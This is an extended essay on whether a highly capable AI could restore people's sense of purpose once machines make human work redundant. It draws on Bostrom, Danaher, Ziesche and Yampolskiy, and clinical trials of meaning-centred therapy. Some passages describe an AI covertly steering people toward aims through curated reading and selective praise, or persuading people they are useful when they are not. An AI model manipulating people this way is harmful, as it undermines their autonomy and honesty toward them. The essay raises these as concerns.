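# Could a highly capable AI restore people's sense of purpose, or would it make the loss worse?

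## Purpose, meaning and nihilism

Paid work gives adults an income and gives many of them a sense of purpose. AI systems may come to do most of that work better and more cheaply than people can. A government could replace the lost income with a payment, but it is much less obvious what would replace the lost purpose. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have begun to treat this as a problem in its own right, and some of them ask whether an AI capable enough to cause it could also solve it.

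The worry is older than AI. Nearly a century ago, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a hundred years people would be four to eight times richer and would scarcely need to work, and he wondered what they would do all day. Working time has since fallen by perhaps a quarter, according to a rough estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024). People used most of their new wealth to consume more rather than work less.

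Language models have made the old prediction feel closer. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman (2026) described having a fit of dread about once a week since the release of ChatGPT at the thought that everyone might someday lose their job. Many people expect the harm to go beyond lost wages. Chan, Bales and colleagues (2026) review research on life without work in *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, and cite an American poll in which 67% of respondents said that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. The poll doesn't show what those respondents thought a person without a job would lack.

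### Four kinds of loss

The simplest possibility is that people would run out of things to aim at. A purpose, in this sense, is an aim or set of aims that a person cares about and that gives direction to what they do. Another fear is that people would lose felt meaning, the experience that one's life makes sense and matters. Philosophers are usually concerned with meaning in life, which is whatever in fact makes a life meaningful and may or may not be the same as felt meaning. Some people also fear the spread of nihilism, the claim that nothing is worth doing or that no life has meaning.

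A person can lose their purpose without losing meaning or becoming a nihilist. If a woman runs a food bank and it closes because hunger in her town has ended, she may have nothing left to aim for. But the good she did was real, she can still look back on those years as time well spent, and she has no doubt that some things are worth doing.

Suppose instead that the food bank stays open and she goes numb. She plans each week's deliveries and families eat, but she no longer feels that the work matters. She has lost felt meaning but still has her aims, and on some views the meaning itself remains too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007) discusses a similar figure, a stereotyped Mother Teresa whose charity work bores and alienates her.

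Or suppose that a driver sells every food parcel, so the people she means to feed get nothing. She never finds out, and her aims and feelings stay the same, but many philosophers would say that her life has lost much of its meaning. Finally, she might read some philosophy, be convinced by an argument that nothing matters, and still turn up on Monday, as fond of the place as ever.

That last version is psychologically a little strange, because people who conclude that nothing matters often feel empty as well. But a depressed person may hold no view about whether life has meaning, and the arguments for nihilism do not depend on anyone's mood. Some nihilists reason that only God or a soul could give life meaning and that neither exists. Others argue that objective values would be too strange to exist, or that a human life is too small, compared with all of space and time, to have the most important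 sort of meaning. None of these arguments depends on what machines can do, so AI would not make them any sounder. AI could still strip particular lives of meaning, for instance if meaning requires producing something of value and machines leave people nothing of value to produce. But that loss would result from people's circumstances, whereas nihilism is a claim about every life in any circumstances.

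Meaning is also distinct from happiness and from moral goodness. Robert Nozick's "experience machine", an imagined device that gives its user any experience they like, could make someone very happy, but few philosophers think a life spent inside it would be meaningful. Becoming an excellent dancer may add meaning to a life without making the dancer a better person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers also think meaning comes in degrees. AI could therefore take away some of the meaning in a life without taking all of it.

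Whether the numb manager still has a meaningful life depends on what makes a life meaningful. According to subjectivism about meaning, a life is meaningful if the person living it cares about, or is fulfilled by, what fills it. A stock example is someone devoted to collecting a big ball of string: for a subjectivist, that life is meaningful if the collector cares enough about the string. Objectivism about meaning holds that a life is meaningful only if it contains things of worth, whatever the person feels, and the usual examples of worth are moral action, enquiry and creative work. The numb manager's life passes this test and the string collector's fails it. The hybrid view, which owes much of its influence to the philosopher Susan Wolf, asks for both caring about something and its being worth caring about, so neither of the two qualifies. (Reference works often file the hybrid view under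 objectivism, since it too denies that caring is enough.)

### Shallow and deep redundancy

The size of the threat depends on how much human activity machines take over. *Deep Utopia* (Bostrom, 2024), the most extended treatment of the question, is set in a "solved world" where AI has arrived safely and its benefits are available to everyone. Bostrom distinguishes two conditions that such a world might bring.

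Shallow redundancy means that the economy needs little or no paid human work. Customers may still insist on a human being for some jobs, and Bostrom suggested priests and politicians as examples in an interview with Johnathan Bi (*Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*, 2025). People would lose their jobs, but much of what they did in their free time would still have a practical point, because they could only get fit, learn Portuguese or bring up children by making the effort themselves. According to the philosopher Matthew Hammerton's review of Bostrom's book, also titled *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom regards this as a "relatively superficial" problem, which a good culture of leisure could answer.

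Bostrom uses the term "deep redundancy" for a condition in which machines are better than people at paid work and almost anything else done for a practical end, so people lose the practical reason to do these things themselves. In his deliberately extreme examples, tiny robots condition the body during sleep, so nobody needs to exercise, and an AI edits new knowledge straight into the brain, so nobody needs to study. In a blog review of Bostrom's book, Calum Chace adds shopping, gardening and even parenting to the list.

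Under shallow redundancy, a gardener can no longer sell vegetables at a profit, but she still has to dig if she wants a garden. Under deep redundancy, a machine would make her a better garden overnight, and other machines would supply the exercise and calm she used to get from digging. Any reason she still had to garden would have to lie in gardening itself. That reason may be weaker than it seemed. According to Bostrom, as summarized in Arena Magazine's review *A Solved World*, many activities that people think they value for their own sake have a large practical component. Parenting is a harder case because a parent who insists on raising a child whom an AI nanny would raise better may leave the child worse off. Still, Bostrom thinks relationships are among the likelier sources of purpose to survive, since people value them partly for the tie to one particular person.

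In the Clearer Thinking interview, Bostrom described purpose in a more demanding sense than the plain one above, as something worthwhile that takes a person effort over time to achieve and draws on their different capabilities. On that account, deep redundancy is a problem because people could get what they want without that effort. A person could still want a garden, but they would only have to ask for it. He compared practical necessities to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together and gives them a shape.

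Nobody has yet lived under deep redundancy. Researchers have studied the unemployed, the retired and lottery winners at length, but these people all live in a world where human effort still gets things done, and most have neighbours with jobs. Their experience is fairly direct evidence about shallow redundancy, but it applies to deep redundancy only by analogy.

### Measuring mood, satisfaction and purpose

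Most of the relevant evidence comes from surveys. The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), a guide for national statistical offices, divides people's reports about their own lives into three components and recommends measuring all three.

Mood, or "affect", is how a person feels over a short period. The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) includes questions about how people felt yesterday, such as "How about happy?" and "How about worried?", which they answer on a scale from 0 (not "at all") to 10 ("all of the time"). Because one person's yesterday may have been unusual, the guide reserves these questions for surveys of at least 2,000 people.

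Life satisfaction is a person's overall judgement of how their life is going. The standard question is "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", again on a scale from 0 to 10. Answering it requires reflection, and someone in a bad mood can still give a high answer.

The OECD counts sense of purpose as part of eudaimonia, a feeling that one is living well. Its main question on eudaimonia is about how worthwhile people feel the things they do in their lives are. Gallup, the polling company, asks more directly, "Do you feel your life has an important purpose or meaning?"

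Answers to these questions can change independently. Work is often unenjoyable, and people without it have more time for leisure, so some research finds that the unemployed report much the same daily mood as the employed but significantly lower life satisfaction, as Chan and colleagues note. A researcher who asked only about yesterday's feelings would conclude that unemployment does little harm. The lower life satisfaction may be partly due to losing what the psychologist Marie Jahoda called the latent benefits of work, the things a job gives besides pay.

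*What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, by the economist Betsey Stevenson, presents Gallup data from 132 countries. Life satisfaction is substantially higher in rich countries, but people in poor countries are more likely to say that their life has an important purpose or meaning. The psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener found that the negative link between income and meaning disappears once they account for how religious people are, so the pattern does not show that wealth itself reduces meaning. In Japan, where the government began asking about *ikigai* (roughly, what makes life worth living) in 2024, richer people reported slightly more of it, but the link with income was much weaker than for life satisfaction. Volunteering and community life mattered more. If AI made everyone rich, surveys might well show higher life satisfaction but no gain in purpose.

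Psychologists commonly divide felt meaning into three parts that can vary separately: purpose, significance (the sense that one's life matters) and coherence (the sense that one's life is understandable). Fung and Fung (2021), in *Age differences in experiencing meaning in life*, surveyed 241 young adults and 114 older ones in Hong Kong and found that the older group scored higher on coherence but lower on purpose. The gap in purpose was small and only just statistically significant, and a single survey cannot separate the effects of age from those of generation. Even so, a questionnaire that combined the parts into one score could have missed both differences.

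The OECD lets respondents decide what counts as worthwhile, which is sensible for a statistical office. But the food-bank manager whose driver secretly sells the parcels would give herself a ten. Unless subjectivism is true, the answers therefore measure felt meaning rather than meaning in life, and no better questionnaire would remove that limit.

### How an AI could act on purpose

An AI could affect a person's purpose in at least four ways, which differ in how much they leave to the person. The most familiar is counsel, in which the system asks what someone cares about, suggests things to try and leaves the decision to them. By 2024 some people already preferred taking their problems to an AI rather than a friend, as Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking, remarked to Bostrom with some unease. Counsel can also include arguments against nihilism, since argument is the ordinary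 way to deal with a belief.

An AI could instead arrange surroundings where effort matters. Hammerton reports Bostrom's suggestion that AI could design absorbing tasks and challenges for people, which Bostrom calls "artificial purpose". The goal of each task has to rule out shortcuts, just as a golfer agrees not to carry the ball to the hole. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander highlights a more drastic version that Bostrom mentions only in passing, in which some zones have no machines to rescue climbers, so anyone who falls into a crevasse there really dies.

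Influence can also go unnoticed. A system could lead someone to adopt an aim, and to believe they had arrived at it alone, by choosing what they read, introducing them to certain people and praising some of their ideas more warmly than others. Ordinary technology would be enough for this, and it might happen unintentionally if the company running the system were only trying to keep its users interested.

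The remaining possibility is to change the brain directly. Bostrom told Bi that to install a skill this way, a machine would have to read the brain's existing connections, work out what they encode, calculate how to add the new knowledge without damaging the old or changing the personality too much, and then physically make the changes. He thought this would take a mature superintelligence, and installing an aim would presumably be no easier. Producing only the feeling of meaning may be much simpler. Alexander points out that people often describe a trip on the drug MDMA as the most meaningful experience of their lives. The result could be a person who feels abundant meaning but has very little to feel it about. Chace retells Bostrom's example from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, in which a character called Peer rewires his own mind to take great joy in carving chair legs and goes on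 to carve hundreds of thousands of them, never bored by a life that looks extremely boring from outside.

A supplied purpose is one that someone has because an AI gave, designed or induced it. The term fits Peer's case well if we imagine an AI doing the rewiring. It fits advice less well, since a person who takes up the cello after a chatbot mentions it might have done the same after talking to a neighbour.

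People disagree about whether any of this would help. Some hold that an AI with a full grasp of human psychology could restore a lost sense of purpose. Others hold that purpose depends on a person's agency, meaning their capacity to choose aims and bring things about through their own decisions and effort, so such help would fail or deepen the loss. Still others expect people to find purpose without treatment, even if nobody needs their effort. *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* (Scripter, 2026) describes a similar view as common, namely that people can find the goods of work elsewhere, often in better activities.

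## The case that an AI expert in psychology could restore purpose

Therapists already try to relieve a lost sense of meaning, much as they try to relieve anxiety or depression. People who expect AI to repair the loss of purpose imagine a far better therapist, one that understands each person's mind more fully than any human could and may have other tools besides talk. Their reasoning runs roughly like this:

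1. A person who has lost their sense of purpose is in a psychological state, and that state has causes.
2. Acting on the causes of a psychological state can change it.
3. A sufficiently capable AI would find the change that each person needs and bring it about.
4. After that change, nothing of value is left unrepaired.

If these claims are true, such an AI could repair the loss completely. This argument is reconstructed from several writers, and no single author defends all of it. Bostrom, the best known of them, has doubts about the final step.

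The argument depends most on its final step, because the other three show only that an AI could change how people feel or what they want. Suppose the manager's food bank closes because hunger in her town has ended, and an AI works out exactly what used to make her working week feel worthwhile and gives her that feeling back. She is no longer miserable, which is a real gain, but she still has nothing to do during the week. An objectivist would say her life lacks something until she fills that time with things of worth. Subjectivism seems more favorable to the argument, but a person can have a sense of purpose directed at nothing without caring about anything.

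The AI could do better by giving her a new aim along with the feeling, such as restoring old clocks. If she really came to care about the clocks, a subjectivist would have no remaining objection. An objectivist would still ask whether restoring clocks is worth anyone's time when a machine could restore the whole collection in a few hours. The argument is therefore strongest when the AI restores aims as well as feelings. The writers who come closest to making this argument differ mainly in how much of each they would have technology supply.

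### Changing the brain

The most direct way to restore a sense of purpose would be to produce the feeling itself, without any activity. In his account of *Deep Utopia* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that life in a solved world could only get so bad, because people could safely "wirehead", or use technology to produce pleasure directly in their brains. Anyone who found nothing else to do could at least live in bliss. He imagines someone walking through the woods at sunrise and feeling the joy of a first child's birth, Einstein's excitement at glimpsing relativity and a saint's ecstasy all at once, so the bliss needn't resemble a drugged stupor. Anyone who still found this empty could have a feeling of meaning added, which Alexander thinks would be trivial for a civilisation that advanced.

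If he is right, nobody in a solved world has to feel bored or empty. Alexander worries that people might feel happy and full of meaning and be wrong to feel that way. Many people see wireheading as cheating, and he reads much of Bostrom's book as an attempt to satisfy people with increasingly strict ideas of cheating. Someone who objects only to wireheading could acquire the taste of a great critic and spend centuries on great art, and someone who wants a chance of failure could climb Everest without help from machines.

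Purpose is harder to restore when people insist on making a difference to somebody else. According to Alexander, Bostrom suggests that a friend could pledge to be sad unless a climber reaches the summit, and could have the sadness induced if it didn't come naturally. Alexander finds this "a little gimmicky". For people who also don't want a purpose that someone else decided to give them, the best answer he finds in Bostrom's book is ritual, since a robot can't fast on Yom Kippur on anyone's behalf. He suspects the book has nothing to offer someone who wants to make a unique contribution to many living people's lives, but adds that most people don't make one now.

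Bostrom treats the feeling of purpose as easy to restore, but he doesn't claim that restoring it would fix everything. He told Clearer Thinking that pleasure might be "the most important single thing", and that people who look down on a life of bliss might change their minds if they sampled it. But he also said that a solved world might require people to give up or fundamentally rethink some of their values, and when Greenberg asked which ones, he began with purpose. His remark about sampling is weaker than it sounds, because if technology can make anything feel meaningful, it can make wireheading feel meaningful too. The approval of people who had tried it would then show little more than that it worked.

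The philosopher David Pearce, who founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom in 1998, wants a more thorough change. According to EA Forum's short profile *David Pearce*, he argues that it is technically feasible to abolish suffering by replacing our evolved motivational systems, which depend on it, with "information-sensitive gradients of intelligent bliss". The gradients would let feelings keep guiding choices even though nothing felt bad. A person who felt equally wonderful whatever happened would have no emotional reason to do one thing rather than another, and might end up like Egan's Peer, who never tires of his carving. With gradients, another day of carving could feel a little less wonderful than visiting a friend, and that difference would steer the person towards the friend.

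Pearce said that in a 2025 talk he explored how AI, combined with "germline reform" (changing the genes that parents pass to their children), could help fix the problem of suffering on Earth. Such genetic changes would protect future children but would not help an adult who has just lost a job.

Pearce's programme is also about suffering in general, and a sense of meaninglessness is only one form of it. Applying the programme to purpose assumes that people feel empty mainly because of their biology and less because they have nothing to do. Some indirect evidence links emptiness to mood. *The relationship between purpose in life and depression and anxiety* (2023), a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) covering 66,468 people, found a correlation of −0.49 between purpose and depression. People with more purpose tend to be less depressed, but the correlation can't show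 which causes the other, and a common cause such as losing a job could lower both purpose and mood. Differences in depression also account for only about a quarter of the variation in purpose, so many people might still lack purpose even if an AI abolished depression.

The profile adds that Pearce considers his project compatible with many different values. This is meant to reassure people that they could stop suffering without changing what they care about. But it is a problem for a cure, because a man who has always wanted to be needed would still want that after the treatment and would still not be needed, though he would mind less.

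### Building worlds to suit the person

In a gentler version of the argument, the AI gives people things to do, and the feelings come from doing them. Its main proponents are Soenke Ziesche, an independent researcher, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. In *Introducing the concept of ikigai to the ethics of AI*, they coined the term "i-risk", short for ikigai risk, for scenarios in which people can no longer pursue whatever gives them a reason to live. They place it beside the better-known categories of existential risk, in which humanity dies out, and suffering risk, in which people suffer severely and continuously. People in an i-risk scenario might be healthy, safe and comfortable but still lack a reason to live.

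Ziesche and Yampolskiy offer a remedy in a later paper, *Mapping the potential AI-driven virtual hyper-personalised ikigai universe*. They borrow a distinction from Japanese writers between *ikigai kan*, the feeling that life is worth living, and *ikigai taishō*, the activities and situations that give rise to it. They argue that AI is reducing the number of such activities in the real world, including creative ones like composing and writing, because it is frustrating to do something for love when a machine does it far better in a fraction of the time. They therefore propose that AI should create new activities in virtual worlds, fitted to each person.

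They go through five kinds of activity that the Japanese literature treats as sources of ikigai: things worth doing, play, work, learning and teaching. A person who likes walking in the country could explore an invented landscape, zoom in on its insects and hear its bats. Someone who likes looking after a pet could have a creature cuter than anything they have seen. A keen linguist could learn a language the AI has made up, then teach it to simulated students. Doctors could treat simulated patients, and researchers could work out the physics or history of a world nobody has studied.

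The matching would work much like a dating app. The system would first survey someone's interests and recommend activities that had suited similar people. It would then monitor how the person got on, adjust the activity to strengthen their sense of purpose, and offer praise. Ziesche and Yampolskiy distinguish this from entertainment, which they say is often mindless and passive and can lead to addiction. They accept that many people won't find the idea attractive at first, but argue that people have got used to stranger technologies and that collecting items in a virtual world doesn't differ significantly from collecting stamps.

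The stamp comparison is reasonable but limited. Stamp collecting never had much practical point, so a collector loses little by doing it in a virtual world, but the same isn't true of medicine. If the simulated patients can't suffer, the doctor cures nobody, however absorbing she finds the work. If they can suffer, then on Ziesche and Yampolskiy's own view their interests count and nobody may harm them, yet the virtual world would have to make them ill to keep the doctor busy. Teaching is easier to defend, because a student who could think and feel might be glad of the lesson, but the AI could presumably have created a student who already knew it.

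The matching also depends on measuring ikigai, and Ziesche and Yampolskiy say that few measures exist. They describe one, the ikigai-9, in which people respond to nine statements. Some are about a person's state of mind, such as "I often feel that I'm happy", but three are about the person's place in the world: having an impact on someone, contributing to someone or to society, and being needed by something or someone. An AI could raise those three scores by arranging for people to be useful or by persuading them that they are, and the scores would not show which it had done. Under deep redundancy, persuasion would usually be easier. Ziesche and Yampolskiy hope that AI will find better measures in the data that people generate in virtual worlds, but those would also track whether people feel useful rather than whether they are.

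The philosopher John Danaher offers some support. In a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of Meaning in Life*, he challenges the common assumption that a virtual life must be less meaningful than an ordinary one. He gives four arguments that people can find meaning in virtual reality, answers four objections, and ends up "cautiously optimistic". If he is right, the fact that Ziesche and Yampolskiy's worlds are virtual does not rule out finding meaning in them. It would take a further argument to show that these worlds could make up for everything people had lost outside them.

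### Trials of treatment for lost meaning

These proposals all depend on treatment being able to increase a person's sense of meaning. The best evidence on this comes from cancer medicine, where researchers have run randomised trials of therapies designed to do so. People with advanced cancer often lose their work, roles and plans and have little time to form new ones, though the cause is illness rather than AI.

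The best-known treatment is meaning-centred psychotherapy, which draws on the work of the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl. *The Present State of Existential Interventions Within Palliative Care*, a review of nineteen randomised trials, describes the group version. Over eight weeks, patients learn about, discuss and do exercises on where people find meaning, how cancer has changed their sense of who they are, and what legacy they will leave. In one trial, William Breitbart and colleagues randomly assigned 90 patients with advanced cancer to these groups or to supportive group therapy. Patients in the meaning-centred groups improved significantly more in spiritual well-being, a broader measure that includes a sense of meaning and peace.

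A larger trial tested a version for individuals. *Individual meaning-centered psychotherapy for the treatment of psychological and existential distress* (2018) reports on 321 patients with advanced cancer, of whom 109 had the meaning-centred therapy, 108 had supportive psychotherapy and 104 had an enhanced form of usual care. The researchers followed them until 16 weeks after treatment. Compared with usual care, the meaning-centred therapy improved five of the seven outcomes, including sense of meaning, with effect sizes between 0.1 and 0.34. An effect size is the difference between two groups divided by the typical spread of individual scores, and by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The therapy's advantage over supportive psychotherapy in sense of meaning was 0.19. That would put the average patient in the meaning-centred group above about 58% of the patients in the supportive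 group, where 50% would mean no difference.

These patients may have reported more meaning only because their mood improved and they then rated everything more highly. Rosenfeld, Cham and colleagues examined this possibility in *Why is Meaning-Centered Group Psychotherapy (MCGP) effective?*, using data from two trials in which 124 patients attended meaning-centred groups and 94 attended supportive ones. They concluded that a greater sense of meaning led to the improvements in quality of life, depression and hopelessness. If so, a therapist can work on meaning directly, and it isn't merely a by-product of mood. The analysis can't be conclusive, because researchers can randomly assign patients to a therapy but not to a gain in meaning.

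A more recent trial of a different therapy found no effect. Henry, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of the Meaning‐Making Intervention (MMi)*, studied 239 people in Montreal who had recently learned they had advanced cancer. Eighty had three or four weekly sessions with a mental health professional, in which they talked about what the diagnosis meant to them, reviewed how they had coped with earlier troubles, and reconsidered their goals given that their lives might be shorter. Another 80 spent a similar amount of time with a sympathetic listener who had no professional background in health care and had been told to avoid the subject of meaning. The remaining 79 received only their usual care.

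After two months, the average meaning score in the therapy group had fallen from 19.7 to 19.2 on a scale that runs to 32. It had risen from 19.2 to 19.3 in the listeners' group and fallen from 20.2 to 19.7 in the usual-care group. None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant, either then or at four and six months, and therapy showed no benefit for anxiety, depression or quality of life. The trial was only about half the size that Henry and colleagues had planned, so it could have missed a small effect. The confidence intervals more or less rule out a gain over usual care larger than a quarter of the usual spread in scores, or a gain over the listeners' group larger than a third. An advantage of 0.19, like the one in the 2018 trial, could still have gone undetected.

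The results of reviews that pool many trials also differ. Park, Pustejovsky and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of psychosocial interventions on meaning and purpose in adults with cancer*, combined 29 randomised trials with 2,305 patients and survivors and found an average effect size of 0.37. Therapies designed to increase meaning had a larger effect (0.42) than therapies with other aims (0.18), as one would expect if the content of the therapy matters. But many of the trials were small, and it was often unclear whether the researchers had properly concealed which group the next patient would join.

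Two later reviews found no benefit. In *Psychological and spiritual interventions to enhance meaning in adults diagnosed with cancer*, Martínez Calderón, García Muñoz and colleagues (2023) included only trials that used one standard questionnaire, which left eight trials with 1,682 patients. They found no overall effect on meaning compared with other interventions and rated the certainty of the evidence as low. *Effect of Meaning-in-Life Interventions for Advanced Cancer Patients* (2024) pooled five trials with 718 patients and found no significant effect on spiritual well-being, depression or anxiety. Both reviews included far fewer trials than Park and colleagues did, and the 2023 review covered psychological and spiritual treatments in general, many of which don't focus on meaning. The disagreement is still a reason to think that the true effect is small or depends heavily on the therapy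 and the patient.

The choice of comparison group makes a large difference. Manco and Hamby (2021), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Interventions That Promote Meaning in Life*, looked beyond cancer at 33 randomised trials among people facing illness or adversity. The average effect was large, at 0.85, when the comparison group got nothing in particular, but only about 0.32 when it got some other treatment or activity. (The abstract prints this as ".032", but its confidence interval, 0.09 to 0.55, is centred on 0.32.) The two figures come from different sets of trials, so one can't simply subtract one from the other. Still, the gap suggests that much of the apparent effect of a meaning therapy comes from things any decent programme provides, such as attention, company and the expectation of feeling better.

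Drugs are the existing treatment closest to Bostrom's direct route. *PAM trial protocol* describes a study combining meaning-centred therapy with microdoses of a psychedelic in people with advanced cancer. It is a feasibility study, meant mainly to find out whether a full trial would be practical. Microdoses are also too small to cause a trip, so the study won't reveal much about the overwhelming experiences of meaning that people report on full doses. Those reports show that the brain can produce a very strong feeling of meaning for a few hours, but for a cure it would matter more whether everyday life felt worthwhile a year later.

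### From modest effects to a cure

If the more favourable figures are right, a good therapy raises felt meaning by about 0.4 standard deviations. Bringing someone from the bottom tenth of the population up to the average would take a gain of about 1.3, more than three times as much. A few people in the trials may have improved far more than the average, and perhaps an AI could learn who they were and why. But the trials give no sign of a treatment that reliably lifts people out of emptiness, and they followed participants for only months, whereas a cure for the loss of purpose might have to last fifty years.

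A defender of the argument can fairly reply that a few sessions with a human therapist are a poor guide to what a superintelligence could do. Nobody could have predicted penicillin's effects by pooling trials of earlier treatments. An AI could spend thousands of hours with someone, remember all of it, and change its approach as soon as something stopped working. Henry and colleagues suspect that their therapy may have been too short, and they cite a meta-analysis in which more sessions were associated with larger effects, though on depression and anxiety. They also point out that they accepted patients whether or not they were in distress. Someone whose life already feels meaningful has little to gain from the treatment, so a trial among people who had lost their sense of purpose might have had better results.

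These points are reasonable, so the small effects don't refute the argument. The comparison with the listeners is a stronger objection. The professionals in the Montreal trial had 42 hours of training in the therapy and tailored it to each patient's life story. The listeners had 32 hours of training in being warm and attentive, and their patients did just as well. If people in this position benefit mostly from having company, an AI's greater expertise in psychology may help them less than the argument assumes. An AI could also offer company, and far more of it than any volunteer. Trials of chatbot therapy have some bearing on whether its company would do people as much good.

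These therapies help patients see meaning in something they already have, usually a past in which they worked, raised children or looked after someone. A therapist in the Montreal trial asked patients to remember how they had got through earlier troubles. In meaning-centred therapy, therapists ask patients to think about their legacy. *The effects of narrative care combined with life review on psychological distress* reports a randomised trial among hospice patients in which part of the treatment was a review of the patient's own life. Those who had the treatment reported more meaning and less distress afterwards than the control group.

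The first people to live under deep redundancy would have a past like that too. The food-bank manager could look back on the families she fed, and a patient AI might help her see how much that work had mattered. Her granddaughter, born after machines had taken over all useful work, would have much less to look back on. The AI would have to create sources of meaning for her as well as draw her attention to them, and no trial of these therapies has tested that.

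A planned trial may come a little closer to testing therapy for people who are no longer needed. *Meaning-Centered Psychotherapy for Cancer Caregivers* is the protocol for a study of 200 people who look after someone with cancer. Half will receive meaning-centred therapy and half supportive therapy, and the researchers will follow them for up to a year after treatment, including some whose relative dies in that time. Those caregivers will lose a person they love, and often also the task that organised their days. Unlike most people in earlier trials, they will have stopped being needed, but their grief will make the results hard to interpret.

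These points apply to an AI that counsels people or finds them things to do, but hardly to technology that changes the brain directly. The argument for that technology is that feelings depend on the brain, so a good enough technology could produce any feeling and sustain it. Many philosophers and scientists would accept something like this in principle, though nobody knows how to do it. Even if they are right, this would show only that an AI could restore felt meaning, because the technology would change only feelings. A woman who knew that the machine had done this to her might reasonably ask what she should now do with her life, and she might want to answer that for herself.

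## The case that purpose depends on one's own agency

Some people think that nobody else could answer that question for her, however well they understood her mind. In their view, having a purpose is partly a matter of doing things, so a therapist or a machine can't simply put it back. Philosophers, psychologists and essayists have each contributed to the argument, which runs roughly like this:

1. Having a purpose consists partly in bringing things about through one's own decisions and effort.
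2. Whatever an AI brings about for a person is not that person's own doing.
3. So the more an AI does for people, the less remains for them to have a purpose in.

Critics of AI draw two conclusions from this, often without separating them. The weaker one is that an AI cannot supply purpose, because it can give people results, feelings and suggestions but cannot exercise their agency for them. The stronger one is that an AI's help makes the loss of purpose worse. Someone could accept the weaker conclusion and still welcome the help, just as people who know that nobody else can get fit for them still pay for a gym.

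Purpose seems to require a chance of making a difference, though not success. A campaigner who fails for forty years has still had a purpose all along. But an aim can't direct people's actions if the outcome will be the same whatever they do. If machines will feed every family in town, a food-bank manager can still hope that the families eat, but that hope gives her nothing to do. Some aims protect the chance of making a difference because they include the person's own part. Someone who wants to climb a mountain on foot, for example, can't have anyone else do it for them.

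### What makes a success one's own

The philosopher Gwen Bradford has a detailed theory of why it matters who does a thing. In *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), a summary of her book *Achievement*, she describes an achievement as a difficult and competent process that ends in a product. The product needn't be worth anything. The first ascent of Everest was a great achievement, even though standing on the summit does nobody any good. A passenger who gets there by helicopter has hardly achieved anything. The process must be competent because people can also succeed by luck. Danaher's *The Intrinsic Value of Achievements* (2017) gives the example of winning the lottery, which is extremely difficult in one sense but takes no skill.

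According to the philosopher Hasko von Kriegstein's *Review of Gwen Bradford* (2016), Bradford holds that an activity's difficulty depends only on how much intense effort it takes the person doing it, so tying a shoelace can be an achievement for someone who has recently lost an arm. She defines competence, roughly, as having enough justified true beliefs about how one's actions lead to the result.

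Someone who asks an AI for a mathematical proof makes almost no effort, and if they can't follow the proof, they have few true beliefs about how it came about. On Bradford's account, they have achieved next to nothing. But a lot of help leaves the person with part of the work to do. A mathematician who lets a machine check the routine cases may work as hard as ever on the rest, and her part of the result is still an achievement.

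Bradford explains the value of achievement through perfectionism, the theory that it is good for human beings to exercise the capacities most characteristic of them. Achievement exercises reason because it takes competence, and it exercises the will because it is difficult. Von Kriegstein doubts that everyone who values the will means sheer effort, since some would say a good will is one that chooses rightly. He also wonders what Bradford would say about people so absorbed in a task that they work very hard without having to force themselves.

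A more relevant objection of his is that if difficulty depends only on a person's own effort, then an Olympic gold medal was no more of an achievement for Michael Phelps than swimming a mile was for a struggling eight-year-old. This is a problem for Bradford's theory, but the same feature would be reassuring in a world of superior machines, because a task would be just as difficult for a person even if a machine could do it effortlessly. She points out that people bake bread and brew beer when they could easily buy better.

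In *The Competition Account of Achievement-Value*, Dunkle offers a less comforting rival theory, that difficulty depends on how hard others would have to work to compete. On this view, a human achievement loses value once a machine could easily match it, but only if machines count among those others. Nobody thinks less of a sprinter because cars are faster, which suggests that only people count. I doubt that settles the question for medicine or engineering, where people care about the result as well as the contest.

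Achievement is also not quite the same as purpose, as the example of the failed campaigner shows. Bradford's theory is more directly relevant to meaning in life. If objectivism or the hybrid view is true, and achievement is one of the things that have worth, then an AI that does everything for people removes one way for their lives to be meaningful, even if they feel fine.

### Severance and passivity

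Danaher thinks that most work is bad for people and that automation could free them from it, but in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) he lists five threats from automation. Machines may cut people off from achievement, which he calls the severance problem. They may monopolise people's attention, and they may make the world so opaque that people treat technology with a kind of superstition. They may manipulate or dominate people in ways that undermine their autonomy, and they may turn people into passive recipients of well-being.

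Some of these threats would apply to an AI that tried to restore purpose. If it steered people towards new aims without their noticing, it would be manipulating them. If nobody could understand why its advice worked, the world would become a little more opaque. But severance and passivity are the most relevant to the argument from agency.

Severance is a break in the link between what people do and the good things that happen in the world. A doctor's work is worthwhile partly because it helps patients get better. If an AI makes the diagnoses and a robot operates, more patients may recover, but the doctor is no longer the reason. A basic income would not repair the link, and Danaher sets the question of income aside in *Will Life Be Worth Living in a World Without Work?* (2016). Severance also does not require mass unemployment. In *AI won't steal your job, just make it meaningless*, Danaher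 argues that people will keep working alongside machines while technology intrudes on the parts of their jobs that gave them purpose and satisfaction.

Danaher and the philosopher Sven Nyholm call such losses at work "achievement gaps". Others have since added "striving gaps", as Scripter reports, because a machine can take over the effort as well as the result. In *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, Scripter distinguishes a weak version of the claim, that automation may create gaps, from a strong version, that it may leave people with fewer chances of achievement on balance. The weak version is hard to deny, but the strong one depends on what people find to do instead. So does the conclusion that AI's help makes the loss of purpose worse. Spreadsheets do sums that clerks used to do, for example, but accountants still have work that requires thought. Under deep redundancy, the reply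 that people can find other things to achieve would fail for any activity with a practical end.

The threat of passivity is that people may become less willing and able to act for themselves. In *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*, Danaher distinguishes a moral agent, who can form goals, act on them and take responsibility for the result, from a moral patient, whom others can benefit or harm but who doesn't take charge of their own moral goals. People can be both. Danaher argues that technology may lead them to exercise their agency less, and he compares agency to a muscle that wastes away without use, but he doesn't claim that technology could take away their status as agents.

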